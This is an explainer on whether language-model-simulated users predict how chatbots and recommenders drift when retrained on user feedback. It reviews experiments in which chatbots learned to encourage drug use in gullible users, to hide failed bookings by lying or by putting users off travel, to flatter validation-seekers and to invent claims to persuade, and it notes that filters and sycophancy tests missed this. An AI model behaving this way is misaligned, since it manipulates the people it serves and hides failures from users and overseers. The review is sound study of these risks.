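# Can LLM-simulated users predict how AI systems drift when trained on user feedback?

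## How training on user feedback forms a loop, and why researchers simulate the users

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. A chatbot is such a model trained further to answer people's requests. A recommender system picks the videos, products or articles that each visitor to a service sees. Companies that run these systems record what people do with the output, and some train the next version on those records. The next version behaves differently, people respond to the difference, and the company trains again. This cycle is called a feedback loop, and drift is the change in the system's behaviour over successive rounds. Drift can be welcome, as when a coding assistant comes to write changes that programmers keep, but it can also lead a chatbot to flatter its users.

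Many researchers use simulated users in place of people to learn where a loop leads before a company runs it on the public. A simulated user is a language model prompted or trained to write, choose or rate as a person would when using an AI system. Whether drift with simulated users predicts drift with real users depends on how well the simulation reproduces each step of the loop.

### One round with a chatbot

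People who use Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to attach a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used these hearts to train the chatbot. The team took a million examples from live traffic, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the chatbot's reply, and a label of one for a heart or zero for none. They used these examples to train a reward model, a program that scores outputs, to estimate how likely a reply is to get a heart. They then trained the chatbot to produce replies that score well on this model and on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the old and new versions. Collecting hearts on the new version and repeating the procedure creates a feedback loop.

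Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the team had to raise the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the training data. Hearts are also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and help with personal writing, and they often come at the end. The update therefore relies on a small and probably unusual part of what people do with the chatbot.

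Some loops run much faster. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant Composer on the behaviour of the programmers who use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions, and releases the result. The company tracks whether the assistant's edits stay in the code and whether the user writes back dissatisfied.

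Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a heart or a thumbs up. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as a kept edit, a click or a return visit the next day. Usage varies in the literature. Han and colleagues call their hearts implicit feedback, although pressing one is plainly a deliberate rating. Explicit feedback is scarce and comes from the people who bother to give it. There is much more implicit feedback, but someone has to interpret it, since a user who stops writing may be satisfied or fed up.

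### One round with a recommender

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a 2020 survey, divides the recommender's cycle into collecting data from users, training a model on the data, and showing users the model's recommendations. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates this cycle in RecLoop. The recommender reads a user's history and produces a list of items. The user picks one, the pick is added to the history, and the recommender retrains on all users' updated histories before the next round. In the paper's example, a person watches several anime clips. The system infers a stronger taste for anime, shows more of it and collects more anime clicks, until travel and science gradually disappear from the feed, even if the person never expressed a dislike of travel.

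In real use, people also find things without the recommender's help, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lets users choose items that the system did not suggest. The user population also changes. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models a service on which recommendations affect who stays, and those who stay affect who joins. In that model, a population that starts out balanced between two groups can settle with one of them over-represented.

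### The loop in notation

Chatbots and recommenders fit the same scheme.

| Symbol | Meaning | Chatbot | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mₜ | model at round t | the version now live | the version now live |
| Pₜ | user population at round t | people and their requests | visitors and their histories |
| y | the model's output | a reply | a list of items |
| r | the user's response | the next message, or leaving | an item chosen, or none |
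| f | feedback the developer records | a heart, an edit kept | a click, a purchase |
| U | the update | training toward higher reward | retraining on longer histories |

A user arrives from Pₜ with a request or a history, x. The model produces y, the user responds with r, and the developer records f. All the records of the round make up a data set Dₜ, and the update yields the next model:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Dₜ)

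The next users come from the population Pₜ₊₁ and interact with the model Mₜ₊₁. The population is indexed by round because Mₜ influences who comes back. If b is a measurable behaviour, such as the share of replies that flatter the user, then drift in b after t rounds is b(Mₜ) − b(M₀).

Response and feedback have separate symbols because a simulator can be good at one and bad at the other. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division between simulators' two roles, writing the user's turns and judging the system's performance. A simulated loop can use a real model and a real update rule, but it has to invent the people, represented by Pₜ, r and f.

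### Kinds of simulated user

User simulation is older than language models. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, define its goal as an agent that can reproduce every action a specific person may take when attempting a specific task on a specific system. Researchers long built such agents from hand-written rules. A rule might make a simulated shopper more likely to click an item the better it fits the shopper's tastes and the closer it is to the top of the list. Such a rule is easy to read, and a researcher can change one number to make every shopper less patient. But the shopper can only choose from a few preset actions. It cannot write a complaint or ask a follow-up question, so hand-written rules suit recommenders far better than chatbots.

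Language models removed that limit. The most common method now is to instruct a model trained as an assistant to play a user, often with a persona prompt that describes the person. The persona can be as simple as an instruction to be impatient and expect short answers. RecLoop uses a more detailed one. A language model reads a real customer's purchase history and writes a first-person profile of interests and buying motives. The simulated customer receives this profile, a memory of its recent picks and the current list, then picks one item and gives a reason. Every few rounds, the language model revises the profile based on the customer's choices. Tastes can therefore change, but every simulated customer picks an item each round and none leaves Pₜ.

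Models trained as assistants write complete, orderly, cooperative messages, whereas people are vague, reveal what they want piece by piece, and stop without saying goodbye. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. The researchers instead trained a model to play the user, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted, then trained the model to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. A conversation of K turns gives K + 1 training examples, and the extra one teaches the model when to stop. When this model played the user, GPT-4o's success rate on coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

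A simulated user can be harder to deal with without being more realistic. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers in a customer-service benchmark and scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled those people. The simulator from Naous and colleagues, which was trained on chat logs, scored 62. Several ordinary models given a prompt scored higher, with the best reaching 76. People compared with other people scored 92.7. The reason for the simulator's lower score may be that training on open-ended chat doesn't carry over to a task in which the customer has to give exact booking details.

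Logs have two further limits. First, they contain many responses but few ratings, so a model trained on them learns r better than f. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tries to fill this gap by training the simulator to evaluate the assistant at each turn as well as write responses. Second, as Balog and Zhai point out, logs come from one system at one time. The WildChat release used to train several simulators, for example, contains conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. As a loop moves Mₜ away from M₀, a simulator trained on those logs must extrapolate how people would respond to behaviour that no user in the logs encountered.

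The choice of simulator affects the trained system. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, kept everything else fixed, and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained against a prompted role-player won 51% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The copy trained against a log-trained simulator won 58%. In both cases, separate language models judged the assistant and supplied the rewards, so the experiment isolates the effect of r and does not test f.

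A simulated twin is a simulated user built from the profile of one real person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had described themselves and rated chatbots two years before. They then had GPT-4o simulate each person from their demographics, values and preferences for how an AI should behave. Each person and their twin went through the same experiment. Comparing people with their twins is a stricter check than comparing group averages, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average.

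### Why researchers simulate

The most obvious reason to simulate users is money. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 participants £12 an hour to judge models that stayed fixed. Sessions took 52 minutes on average, so participant pay came to roughly £5,500. Fifteen rounds of retraining at that scale would cost about £83,000 in participant pay alone, and the same people would have to keep coming back. Yang and colleagues instead simulated up to 20,000 customers over fifteen rounds for each of four recommenders.

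Researchers also simulate users because they cannot repeat an experiment on the same real people from the same starting point, whatever their budget. A person who has spent three weeks with one recommender cannot go back and spend the same three weeks, unchanged, with another. Simulated users can restart from an identical state, so a researcher can change one thing and attribute the difference to it. Logs don't allow this comparison because they record only what people did with the system that was running. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, arranges the methods on a scale from recorded data to full simulation with repeated retraining. Methods closer to full simulation give researchers more control over the conditions but are less connected to observed behaviour.

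Researchers also simulate users to avoid harming real people. A study of whether a chatbot learns to manipulate people must let it try to manipulate its users, whether they are real or simulated. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites both cost and ethics as reasons for training its manipulative chatbots on simulated users only.

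Companies with enough traffic can train on live users instead of simulated ones, an option university researchers rarely have. Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of Composer's environment to simulate, much harder than the computer, and they train on live users partly to avoid the error a simulated user would introduce.

### Three standards for a simulated user

A level match means simulated and real users do something equally often. An effect match means their behaviour changes by the same amount when the AI system changes. A trajectory match means a simulated loop and a real one drift in the same way when they start from the same M₀ and use the same update.

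*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can match real users who dispute what an assistant tells them. A level match means that simulated users object as often as real users do, and an effect match means that their objection rate changes as real users' does when the assistant's answers change. Suppose one in ten real users of a recipe chatbot objects to its answers, and a simulator makes one in ten simulated users object at random, whatever the answer contains. The level match is perfect. If an update then causes the chatbot to leave out oven temperatures, four in ten real users object, but still only one in ten simulated users does. The simulator has no effect match, and it is useless for training because its objections don't show which answers were bad.

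A simulator can also get the level wrong but the effect right. If its users object ten percentage points too often under every version of the chatbot, the error cancels when one version is compared with another. For many training methods, this would be a less serious fault than getting the effect wrong.

Evidence from survey experiments suggests that how well a model predicts people's answers is a poor guide to how well it predicts what changes them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models predict the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries, some of whom had read messages about climate change. The models' errors about individual answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions fitted to human data, but their errors about how much the messages changed people's answers were more than twice as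 large. Across countries, the two kinds of accuracy had a correlation of just 0.10. The language models were small by current standards and nobody held a conversation, so the figures may not transfer to chatbots. Even for chatbots, though, accurate predictions of users' answers would not establish that a model can predict effects.

One cause of the gap is specific to language models. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical simulated user, a 30-year-old man, who talks to one of two health coaches. The language model fills in what the persona leaves open, so it may play a serious athlete with a coach who speaks technically about training, and someone less active with a coach who speaks in general terms. If the two simulated users then report different satisfaction, the cause may be the coach or the change of person. In a randomised experiment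 with people, the coach cannot alter who the participant was beforehand. In the loop, a change from Mₜ to Mₜ₊₁ can therefore alter the simulated population without anybody noticing.

Matching a trajectory requires still more of the simulator. It has to respond correctly to M₁, M₂ and every later model, including behaviour that no real user has yet seen, and it has to lose and gain users as the real service would. An error in the first round changes what users see in the second, and such errors may fade or grow depending on the loop. Two errors can also offset each other and give the right trajectory by luck, so one matching run is weak evidence. Checking for a match requires a real loop to compare with, which few researchers have.

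### Showing that a failure can happen, and forecasting it

How realistic a simulation needs to be depends on the claim it has to support. Some simulations are meant to show that a failure can occur under stated assumptions. Williams and colleagues argue that the significance of their results doesn't depend entirely on how realistic their simulated users are, because it is enough that some real people would reward the harmful behaviour. To support this kind of claim, a simulation must get the direction of the effect right for at least some real users, but it doesn't have to match how common those users are or how the drift unfolds over time.

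To forecast how often a failure will occur, how bad it will be, or how soon it will happen, a simulation must match the real system's trajectory. That trajectory depends on the share of susceptible users, how strongly they react, and how the population changes. Comparing two designs requires less than forecasting. To show that one recommender narrows people's feeds more than another, a simulation has to get the order right but not the amounts. Balog and Zhai note that rankings of search engines tend to hold up when relevance judgments are incomplete, and conclude that a simulator can be useful without being perfect. But their evidence comes from tests without retraining, and an error has many more chances to change the order in a training loop.

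Ekstrand suggests that researchers vary the uncertain assumption, such as the share of users who reward flattery, rerun the simulation at each value and plot the resulting drift. This response curve gives a conditional forecast. Once someone measures the share among real users, researchers can read the expected drift from the curve, provided that the rest of the simulation is sound.

A single bad outcome in a simulation can show that the outcome is possible. A harmless run is harder to use, because the simulated users may have lacked the weakness that the model would have exploited in people. It is reassuring only if it meets the standard for a forecast.

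## Simulated experiments in which chatbots learn to manipulate users

Later work on manipulative chatbots builds on a 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training, over repeated rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. At first it rarely did anything harmful in their tests, but within a few rounds it was encouraging simulated users to gamble, steal and take drugs.

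### Four settings and the users in them

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics. Each included a user's first message and, in the therapy setting, a short profile with the user's age, job, history and character traits. Another model then predicted from the exchange how this user would rate the chatbot's latest reply on a scale from 1 to 10. In most settings the rating model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that the researchers were training. For the advice setting they switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because they found Llama's ratings unrealistic there. They report no comparison of the simulated ratings with ratings from real people.

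Some of the users were gameable, meaning that harmful means such as flattery or deception could lead them to give positive feedback.

| Setting | Situation | What the researchers fixed about users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drink or theft | Gameable users want encouragement; the others want the chatbot to argue against it | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
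| Booking | The booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure | Users dislike errors | To claim success, put the user off the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure about trying something risky | Users rate by how they feel, and those who take the risk enjoy it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political leaning | Users prefer answers that fit their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

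Everything in the third column is an assumption. On overspending, for example, the rating model's prompt stated that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the booking setting, the chatbot's instructions stated that the user would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

### How KTO turns thumbs into training

Many methods of training on human preferences need pairs of replies to the same message, with a record of which reply a person preferred. Users of a live chatbot rarely supply such pairs and instead press thumbs up on a single reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to learn from these single labels, and in their experiments in *KTO* (2024) it matched or beat methods that learn from pairs. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory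 holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss against a reference point, such as their current wealth (*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, 2024).

KTO keeps a fixed reference copy of the model. For a reply y in a context x, it computes what *MR-Align* (2025) calls the implicit reward:

r = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the reply, and π_ref is the probability that the reference copy assigns to it. If training has made the reply more likely, r is positive. KTO then compares r with a reference point z, which measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference copy. The value v of the reply depends on its label:

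- thumbs up: v = λ σ(β(r − z))
- thumbs down: v = λ σ(β(z − r))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, β controls its steepness, and λ is the weight of each kind of label. Training minimises the average of λ − v, which makes liked replies more likely and disliked replies less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, so a reply has little further influence once its probability has moved a long way in the right direction.

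Williams and colleagues applied KTO in rounds. In each round, the current chatbot talked to a new batch of simulated users. The researchers had found that language models were bad at following instructions to give a thumbs up or thumbs down only sparingly, so the researchers ranked the conversations by rating and counted the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on both groups and started the next round with the new model.

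This procedure always produces both labels. Even if every simulated user is satisfied, the least satisfied sixteenth counts as thumbs down, so small differences in predicted ratings can influence the training. Real feedback is less regular. At Meta, for example, users gave hearts to 0.1% of messages.

### Targeting a 2% minority

In the first experiments all users were gameable. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so they reran that setting with a mixed population. Claude gave the gameable users traits suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave the others traits suggesting independence. The chatbot could read these traits in each user's profile, as a commercial chatbot might read notes from earlier sessions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to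 encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

In one pair of conversations, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked a chatbot whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot had been trained with 10% gameable users, and the researchers changed only the owner's character traits between the two conversations. It told him to take the drug when his profile described a man who treated the chatbot's word as absolute truth, but suggested exercise and meditation when the profile described a man open to other ways of handling stress.

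A natural objection is that the profile all but told the chatbot whom to exploit. An appendix tests this with four variations:

- **Clear messages.** The researchers removed the profile but left fairly obvious hints in the user's message. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- **Subtle messages.** With hints that were hard to spot, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
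- **Identical openings.** When both kinds of user began in exactly the same way, only the later conversation could reveal the difference. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
- **Favourite colour.** Gameable users liked red, the others liked blue, and the profiles differed in no other way. Again the chatbot learned faster than it had with the gullible profiles.

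The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful. The appendix therefore shows that the chatbot can use any trait that correlates with the ratings, even without a description of vulnerability. But half of the users in these runs were gameable. Williams and colleagues did not test a 2% gameable minority without the gullible profiles, which is probably the case closest to a real service.

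The experiment assumed that gameable users exist and set in advance their share of the population, what they reward and which traits go with their ratings, so its findings concern what training does under those conditions. The model was safety-trained at the start and explored new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Under KTO, it still quickly learned to give harmful replies, mostly to the users who rewarded them. Harmful behaviour also rose substantially in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models.

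### Safeguards and tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety-training data into every round. Even when this data made up three quarters of the total, it had little effect on the therapy chatbot.

They also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler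 tactic even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. GPT-4o-mini's failure here doesn't depend on whether the feedback comes from real or simulated users, although a stronger model might do better today.

Scores on two public tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one of toxic language barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, the scores were the same as before training, probably because the test questions contain none of the traits that trigger the harmful behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a developer relying on these tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

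### What has to be true of real people

Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general. They argue from the 2% result that a few susceptible people are enough for a chatbot to learn manipulation, and they give several reasons to expect that such people exist. People like to have their views confirmed, they rate a reply before they experience its consequences, and they can't see everything that a chatbot does. Some may deliberately reward harmful replies. The researchers also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found in lower-stakes tasks that training on human feedback can produce models that mislead the people evaluating them.

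This is a good defence of the claim that targeted harm is possible. But the simulation made other assumptions, and the result applies to a real service only if they hold there too.

The susceptible people must prefer the harmful reply when they rate it. A simulated user whose only wish is to hear that overspending is fine lacks the ambivalence of a person who wants permission and is ashamed of wanting it. Such a person might enjoy being encouraged to overspend but still give a thumbs up to the reply that talked them out of it.

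Every simulated user rates every reply, but on a real service, a minority's influence depends on how often its members give ratings. If lonely or dependent users make up 2% of users but rate more often than others, they could supply far more than 2% of the feedback. The chatbot has little feedback from them to learn from if they rarely rate.

The chatbot must then be able to see something that distinguishes these people from everyone else. In the main experiment, the users with gullible profiles were exactly the ones who rewarded encouragement. Real users' traits are unlikely to predict their ratings so reliably, and a chatbot that encouraged the wrong person would risk a thumbs down. Finally, the thumbs ratings must outweigh the rest of the training. Meta's team, for example, combined its reward for hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

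The booking result depends on much weaker assumptions about users. Even users who aren't gullible can give a good rating to a chatbot that falsely claims to have made a booking, if they can't check the claim before they rate the conversation. Of the four settings, this one therefore has the strongest case for carrying over to real users, even though a booking tool that fails every time is artificial.

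Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, varied the share of biased users. GPT-4o-mini played both benign and biased users in 50 therapy scenarios and rated the replies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained Llama on the highest-rated conversations, in some runs using KTO with the lowest-rated ones as negative examples. They then measured deception on a benchmark unrelated to therapy. Without KTO, the deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10%, 28.8% with 20%, 33.5% with 50% and 36.5% when all users were biased.

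Hu and colleagues conclude that 10% of biased users is enough to make a chatbot noticeably more deceptive, but the rise they report at 50% and above is more convincing. Judging by the reported percentages, the benchmark has only about 180 questions, so the difference between no biased users and 10% is about five answers. The rate of deception was also lower at 20% than at 10%. No one checked the simulated ratings against real ones, and the researchers note that truly biased users would be difficult to recruit.

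### When the chatbot can't tell who wants validation

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what a chatbot learns when some users want validation but don't say so. It used the training environment from *RLVER* (2025), in which a language model plays a person with a hidden goal and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each of the chatbot's replies. The final score is the chatbot's reward. In the original environment, 24.6% of the simulated users secretly want to be told that they are blameless. Zhang and colleagues changed this share to 0%, 12% or 50% and kept everything else the same.

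They tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the chatbot told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This figure stayed almost unchanged after training without validation-seekers, but rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-percentage-point increase in their share of users.

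The chatbot became more likely to side with posters whether or not they were at fault. It still distinguished the two groups as well as before, so it had not learned to target anyone. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the effect. The share of at-fault posters it sided with rose by 11 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who did not ask.

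When Zhang and colleagues let the chatbot see each user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the one in the 2024 study. It sided with at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users. So a chatbot that can identify a susceptible minority can exploit that group and treat everyone else well, but if it cannot identify them, their preferences affect how it treats everybody. The 2024 experiment with identical openings falls between these two cases, because some of the harm reached users who did not reward it.

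The two studies' results may conflict on whether chatbots learn to target users by arbitrary cues. In the 2024 study, a user's favourite colour was enough. Zhang and colleagues tried a meaningless tag that marked the user's type, and the chatbot did not learn to target users by it. They tried this in only one run and leave the question open because training in that run had settled into an unusual pattern.

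In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated what simulated users write from how they rate by replacing the emotion score with a rating from a language model that read the conversation without knowing the user's goal. Most of the effect remained, apparently because the users' written reactions revealed their preference for validation. A developer therefore can't remove the problem just by ignoring users' own ratings.

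Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy again missed the change. Two human annotators checked 150 of the chatbot's replies to confirm that the automatic labels were accurate, but nobody checked whether real people who want validation would react as the simulated ones did.

### Winning over an audience

In the studies so far, the researchers told some simulated users to reward validation or encouragement. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave no such instruction and had a model write two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a social media post. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, explained what each one thought, and chose the version that the character would buy, vote for or like. The characters came from a collection of biographies, and the two printed examples are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

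El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the version that most of the simulated audience chose. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The study used one pass of training, so it shows only one cycle of the feedback loop. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts and used another language model to check for violations.

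The paper is best known for large relative increases, including 188.6% more disinformation on social media. That figure reflects a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the share of Qwen's posts containing a number absent from the source article. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. The paper also reports 14% more deceptive marketing, an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches among 1,024 products. This difference could easily be noise, because when El and Zou ran their detector three times on the untrained model's pitches, the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%.

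The choice of audience also affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language in speeches and misrepresentation in sales pitches still increased on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

*Moloch's Bargain* is the only one of these studies that tested the audience's choices with real people. In 925 choices between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, 38 participants picked the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. The simulated audience had preferred it by almost the same margin, so the simulation was a good predictor of how much training increased the appeal of a sales pitch.

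The participants' preference for the trained model's pitches doesn't show that people reward deception. They saw pitches for 49 products, and at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's pitches would have been misleading. The trained model may have won because it wrote livelier copy. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. They did not test the simulated voters or social media users against people.

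*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) found a much larger effect with a more direct reward. The models it trained played a prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a language model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward was the rise in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify than in open conversation.

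Against a stubborn juror, who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the prosecutor went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. By then it used false information in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials when it had trained on a neutral juror who started at 50%. The use of false information carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so the reward did not require deception, but it did not discourage deception either.

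The prosecutor's dishonesty therefore depended partly on how hard the simulated juror was to persuade. A simulator that is too easy to persuade could make the same training look safer than it would be with real people, and one that is too hard to persuade could make it look more dangerous. Wei and colleagues chose the two starting probabilities themselves, and used the same language model to play the juror and identify the invented claims. Their juror heard only the prosecution, whereas a real juror would also hear the defence challenge the evidence.

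## Whether simulated populations are as varied as real ones

The 2024 therapy experiment included gameable users, 2% of the simulated population, only because the researchers specified them. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which users matter needs a simulator that produces them without explicit instructions, about as often as they occur in real life.

Training can multiply the influence of a small group. That experiment counted the highest-rated 6.25% of conversations as thumbs up. If a 2% minority gave the highest ratings, it would supply 32% of the thumbs up. If a simulator produced such people only once in a thousand conversations, they would supply 1.6%, and the researcher could easily miss the drift they cause.

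A simulated population has low recall if it lacks behaviours that real users show, and low precision if it contains behaviours that real users rarely show. Low recall can hide drift that would happen on a real service. Low precision can make the AI system drift in simulation towards responses that few or no real users would favour.

### Measuring the gap

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators for both faults. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat. For each one, they gave the simulator a summary of what the real user had wanted and let it pursue that goal with an AI assistant. They then compared the real and simulated conversations in four steps:

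1. **Describe.** A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation: how they make requests, react to answers, give background and express themselves, and what each message does, such as inform or confirm. The description leaves out the topic, so two curt users get similar descriptions even if one wants a spreadsheet formula and the other a web page.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
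3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means sorts all the descriptions, real and simulated together, into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. **Compare.** P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones. The researchers calculate how far P and Q differ.

In a check of the clusters, 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

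The last step uses three measures. Two are forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the third is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

- forward KL = Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / Q(c)]
- backward KL = Σ Q(c) ln [Q(c) / P(c)]
- JS = ½ Σ P(c) ln [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) ln [Q(c) / M(c)], where M is the average of P and Q

Forward KL, backward KL and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence are all zero when the simulated and real distributions are identical. Forward KL is large when behaviours common among real users are rare in the simulation, so it detects low recall. Backward KL is large when behaviours common in the simulation are rare among real users, so it detects low precision. JS increases with either fault and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

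Suppose there are only three clusters and two invented simulators, A and B:

| | Detailed request | Terse command | Effusive thanks | Forward KL | Backward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 50% | 45% | 5% | | | |
| Simulator A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.695 | 0.419 | 0.121 |
| Simulator B | 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.410 | 0.689 | 0.119 |

Simulator A's forward KL is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) = −0.294 + 0.989 + 0 = 0.695. Nearly all of it comes from the missing terse users. Simulator B's main fault is that it has too many grateful users, which raises its backward KL. JS is almost the same for both simulators, so it measures the size of the gap but doesn't identify which fault caused it.

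If simulator A never produced a terse command, its forward KL would be infinite. Mehri and colleagues avoid this by adding a small amount to every cluster before they calculate KL, so their KL figures aren't on the same scale as those in the table.

### How 24 simulators compared

As a baseline, the researchers matched each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The JS divergence between these two groups of real users was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the best simulators scored about 0.25 and the worst scored 0.61. Simulators were further from the baseline on writing, with scores from 0.41 to 0.66.

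| Simulator | JS on coding | JS on writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM, trained on Reddit opinions | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on chat logs | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Larger models weren't reliably better. The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on both tasks despite having almost nine times as many parameters, though the two are from slightly different releases. Only the Gemma and gpt-oss families improved consistently with size.

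Training a small model to play users helped more. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on chat logs from WildChat, came closest to real users on writing. But the test conversations also came from WildChat, so its score may be inflated.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a person's exact words are a poor target for training, because someone who wrote "bad idea" could just as well have written "not a good start". Their simulator learns to state what lies behind a response, such as the person's beliefs, emotions or stance. A language model scores these statements against what the person actually wrote, and the score is the training reward. Mehri and colleagues tested a version trained on Reddit discussions of personal problems. On coding, it still matched models that are probably far larger, but on writing it did worse than three of the prompted models.

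Resembling a population is different from predicting what each of its members will write. When Wu and colleagues measured how well simulators reproduced the main points of a particular user's next message to an assistant, UserLM-8b scored 2.5 out of 100 and HumanLM 6.1. These low scores matter less than the gaps in the table, because having the right mix of users is more important for a loop than predicting each user's messages.

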